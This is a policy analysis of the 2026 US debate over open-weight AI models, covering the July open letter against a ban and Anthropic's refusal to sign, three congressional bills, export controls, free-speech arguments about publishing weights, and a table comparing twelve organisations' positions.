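Twenty-five organisations published an open letter on 24 July, and Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it with their names. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. They asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions. They also defended ordinary distillation and wanted narrower remedies for unlawful copying.

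At least eight of the first signatories develop open models: Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and Reflection. Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator invest in start-ups. The other companies that signed were Arena, Box, CrowdStrike, Dell, Hugging Face, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow and Telnyx. Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, also signed.

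Mozilla has campaigned for years against online tracking, while Palantir sells data-analysis software to police forces and immigration authorities. They could sign the same letter because it concerned who may publish and use model weights and did not address what police should be allowed to do with them.

Accounts of the letter differ about Amazon because the list of signatories grew. Amazon wasn't among the first 25, but it appears on the much longer list under the same text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. EleutherAI and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, had joined by then. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend following the letter's release, after their absence had drawn attention.

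The signatories asked for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but they didn't mention abuse imagery, the best-demonstrated harm from open models. Some of them knew the problem well, since the founders of Black Forest Labs helped create Stable Diffusion and Hugging Face has had to deal with people uploading models that Civitai banned. Neither Civitai nor Stability AI appears on either list.

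### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that refused to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei set out his three alternatives to a ban in his reply of 27 July. In it, he agreed with the signatories that open models can increase competition and give customers more control, but he did not agree that they necessarily make AI safer. He didn't mention abuse imagery either.

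David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Tech Policy Press, which doesn't share Anthropic's commercial interest, took a position close to Amodei's on testing. In a commentary, it agreed with the signatories that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argued that open models shouldn't be exempt from rules on reducing risk.

On 28 July, a second open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, made the sides harder to tell apart. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI had just signed the letter defending open weights. Someone could consistently support both letters if they thought the main danger came from AI systems doing research inside the leading companies.

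No general ban on Chinese open models seems to have followed. The issue was still under debate on 2 December, when a software industry group urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Nvidia, which led the July campaign, has lost goodwill in Congress. At hearings that week, members of both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over allegations that a customer had diverted Nvidia's chips to China.

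### The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR bills

Congress now has three serious bills on the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. It mentions no exemption for open weights. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

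Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan and others on 23 July, the day before the open-weights letter (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally supported the revision. The bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

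Its July version would have required any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about the model and report incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed a safety framework and an annual audit. The European university and the start-up with the video model would fall far below these thresholds.

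The July version of the bill in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires a "catastrophic risk" to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model used to digitally undress people in photos, one person at a time, would not meet that definition, however many victims there were in total.

The SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is the only proposal with formal support from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs also promises fines and emergency powers to stop a model that poses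 a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before each release. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent organisations for testing.

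These rules would probably affect open models more than closed ones even if the wording treated them alike. Because nobody can recall published weights, a regulator under MONITOR couldn't correct a mistaken approval of an open model, and so would have reason to demand more evidence before approving one. For the same reason, the Commerce Secretary could do little about an open model with the emergency power under SAFE AI beyond stopping American platforms from distributing it.

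SAFE AI would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Open developers would want to know whether this applied after a stranger had fine-tuned the model and connected it to new tools. If it did, the threat of lawsuits could keep some companies from publishing weights even without a ban. If it didn't, developers might try to avoid liability by releasing weights instead of running a service. SB 1047's $10 million rule was one attempt to settle this.

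The bills' chances are uncertain. Democrats will control both houses from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months. Open models that match today's best closed ones in hacking would probably be available long before then, if the lag measured by the UK AI Security Institute persists.

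### Foreign developers and export controls

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators can't work inside Moonshot's offices in China without the Chinese government's permission. American law can bind the American companies that host or run a foreign model, but Moonshot could still publish the weights on a Chinese site. A testing rule that bound only American developers would not cover most of the strongest open models and might encourage people to use those models. Hedlin and an article in Just Security predict the same effect from a ban on American open models.

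Export controls address a different problem because they limit what leaves the United States. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in America. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order worked because Anthropic still had the weights.

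When an American company publishes weights, foreigners can get them too, so applying the same licence rule to a new open model would amount to a ban on publishing it. A January 2025 rule avoided this by controlling the export of some closed weights while exempting published ones, but the Trump administration dropped it before it took effect. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to identify every user, and would do little about domestic misuse.

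Putting Moonshot on the Entity List wouldn't stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3 either. The company would have a harder time buying American chips and software, which might delay its next model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that the government abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and focus more on the firms that give people access to models.

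The closest precedent for a ban on use is the Commerce Department's 2024 order against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The order prohibited new sales and, later, updates in the United States, but people who kept the software faced no penalty. A similar order could make American cloud providers and hosting platforms drop Chinese models, though it wouldn't stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy. If such an order had been in force in July, it might have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its machines.

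China could restrict open weights more effectively than the United States because it has authority over Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. Uren reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Those restrictions could bring about much of what American opponents of a ban feared from Washington.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

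An American law against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If weights count as speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint.

A case about encryption gives publishers some hope. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that source code could be speech and that the government's licensing rules for encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision.

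Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws a similar distinction and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It considers licensing feasible and suggests the approval of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants as possible templates.

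Another article in Lawfare argues that language models in particular have a strong claim to count as "pure speech", because they are made from human expression and produce more of it. If they did count, the government would have to show that a restriction served a compelling interest and went no further than necessary. Preventing a pandemic is surely a compelling interest, so a rule limited to models that had failed a test for weapons capability might survive, but a ban on all large open models would probably be too broad.

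Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and wants any licensing scheme to include free-speech protections from the start. In 1965 the Supreme Court set out such protections for film licensing, requiring the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof, and allow a prompt court decision. Deciding quickly would be difficult for an AI regulator because testing a model properly takes time, and the British and American institutes had only about a week with Kimi K3.

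Chinese developers probably can't invoke the First Amendment from abroad, but their American users might. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for communist propaganda from other countries before they could receive it. But in January 2025 it upheld the law against TikTok, mainly because a Chinese-owned company could collect data about Americans. That reasoning doesn't apply well to weights that people run on their own computers, since the developer receives no data from them.

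### Twelve organisations compared

Positions on abuse imagery don't follow the divisions over frontier models. In early 2024, the Future of Life Institute and Encode joined a campaign to ban harmful deepfakes. That February, Yoshua Bengio and Joy Buolamwini, a leading critic of biased facial recognition, signed an open letter calling for criminal penalties. The letter also called for developers to be liable if their safeguards were too easy to bypass, and few open image models would have strong enough safeguards to meet that standard. In April, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI accepted voluntary principles from Thorn on preventing child abuse material.

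In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter asking the Senate for mandatory, government-set safety standards and independent audits (ARI, 2026). Its signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, but also Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, which mostly work on consumer protection and present harms. The letter wasn't about open weights, but binding standards for advanced AI would presumably apply to open models too.

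| Organisation | Main concern | Restrictions on frontier models | Laws on abuse imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | Child sexual abuse | Wants tests before any AI model reaches the market (2026) | Supports criminal offences for tools built for abuse (2026) |
| Public Citizen | Consumer protection, corporate power | Wants binding standards (September 2026) | Campaigns for state laws against intimate deepfakes (2024) |
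| Mozilla | Openness, concentrated power | Opposes a ban on open weights (October 2023, July 2026) | Not addressed in either statement |
| CDT | Civil liberties | Wanted openness protected (March 2024) | Objected to removal rules in the Take It Down Act (February 2025) |
| Hugging Face | Access to open models | Opposes a ban (July 2026) | Own rules forbid child abuse generators (2026); law not addressed in the July letter |
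| EleutherAI | Open research, including on safety | Raised concerns about SB 1047 (August 2024); opposes a ban (July 2026) | Not addressed in the July letter |
| Encode | Both present and catastrophic harms | Sponsored SB 1047 (2024); wants binding standards (September 2026) | Supported a ban on harmful deepfakes (2024) |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Catastrophic risk | Sponsored SB 1047 (2024); wants binding standards (September 2026) | Not addressed in the September letter |
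| Future of Life Institute | Catastrophic risk | Wants binding standards (September 2026) | Supported a ban on harmful deepfakes (2024) |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk; sells closed models | Wants mandatory tests, opposes a ban (July 2026) | Accepted Thorn's voluntary principles (April 2024) |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models, publishes some open ones | Opposed SB 1047 (August 2024); opposes a ban (July 2026); wants mandatory tests (September 2026) | Accepted Thorn's voluntary principles (April 2024) |
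| Meta | Publishes open models, sells closed ones | Opposed SB 1047 (2024); opposes a ban (July 2026) | Supported the Take It Down Act (2025) |

The September entry for OpenAI comes from *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports that the company asked for capability-based rules, with evaluations that a model must pass before deployment. By the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore wanted similar tests, although OpenAI had signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic had not.

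The positions in this table fit Farahany's prediction poorly. Public Citizen and Mozilla both worry about corporate power, but Public Citizen wants binding standards while Mozilla has mostly resisted restrictions. EleutherAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund differ in much the same way. With only twelve hand-picked organisations, the table can show that such divisions exist but not how common they are. Several of the positions are also compatible, since an organisation can oppose a ban on open weights and still support mandatory tests.

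The safety camp also disagrees about how strict such rules should be. Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that other safety advocates also criticised the bill and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

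### Other explanations for the alliances

Commercial interest explains part of the pattern, since nearly all the July signatories were companies or investors. Whether a company publishes any open models is a better predictor of signing than whether it mainly sells closed ones. Google and OpenAI mainly sell closed models but signed, and both also publish open models, Google's Gemma family and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Masnick points out that Anthropic has never released any weights.

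This account works less well for 2024, when Anthropic came round to a bill that would have added to its own costs. It also doesn't explain the positions of CDT or the Internet Watch Foundation, which don't sell models. Google and OpenAI may have signed partly to avoid the criticism that Anthropic then received, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than those of the first signatories.

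Some participants care which country's models are restricted. The July signatories presented open weights as a source of American leadership, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights as a response to China's lead. Someone who mainly wants American models to win could oppose limits on American developers and welcome limits on Chinese ones. But the positions of Mozilla, Hugging Face, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator didn't depend on which country's models were at risk. All five had opposed or criticised SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to American developers, before they defended open weights against measures aimed at China.

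Present-harm advocates are divided partly because they focus on different types of model. Mozilla defended general access to AI, mostly in disputes about language models, while the Internet Watch Foundation tried to stop image and video generators from producing child abuse material. The two have rarely had to argue over the same release. Catastrophic-risk researchers disagree more directly, since EleutherAI and the sponsors of SB 1047 had the same large language models in mind.

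This separation may not last, because developers increasingly combine text, images and video in one model. If a company wanted to publish the weights of a frontier model that could also make realistic video, child-protection groups would have a reason to join the dispute. Mozilla would then have to say whether its case for openness applied to that model too.
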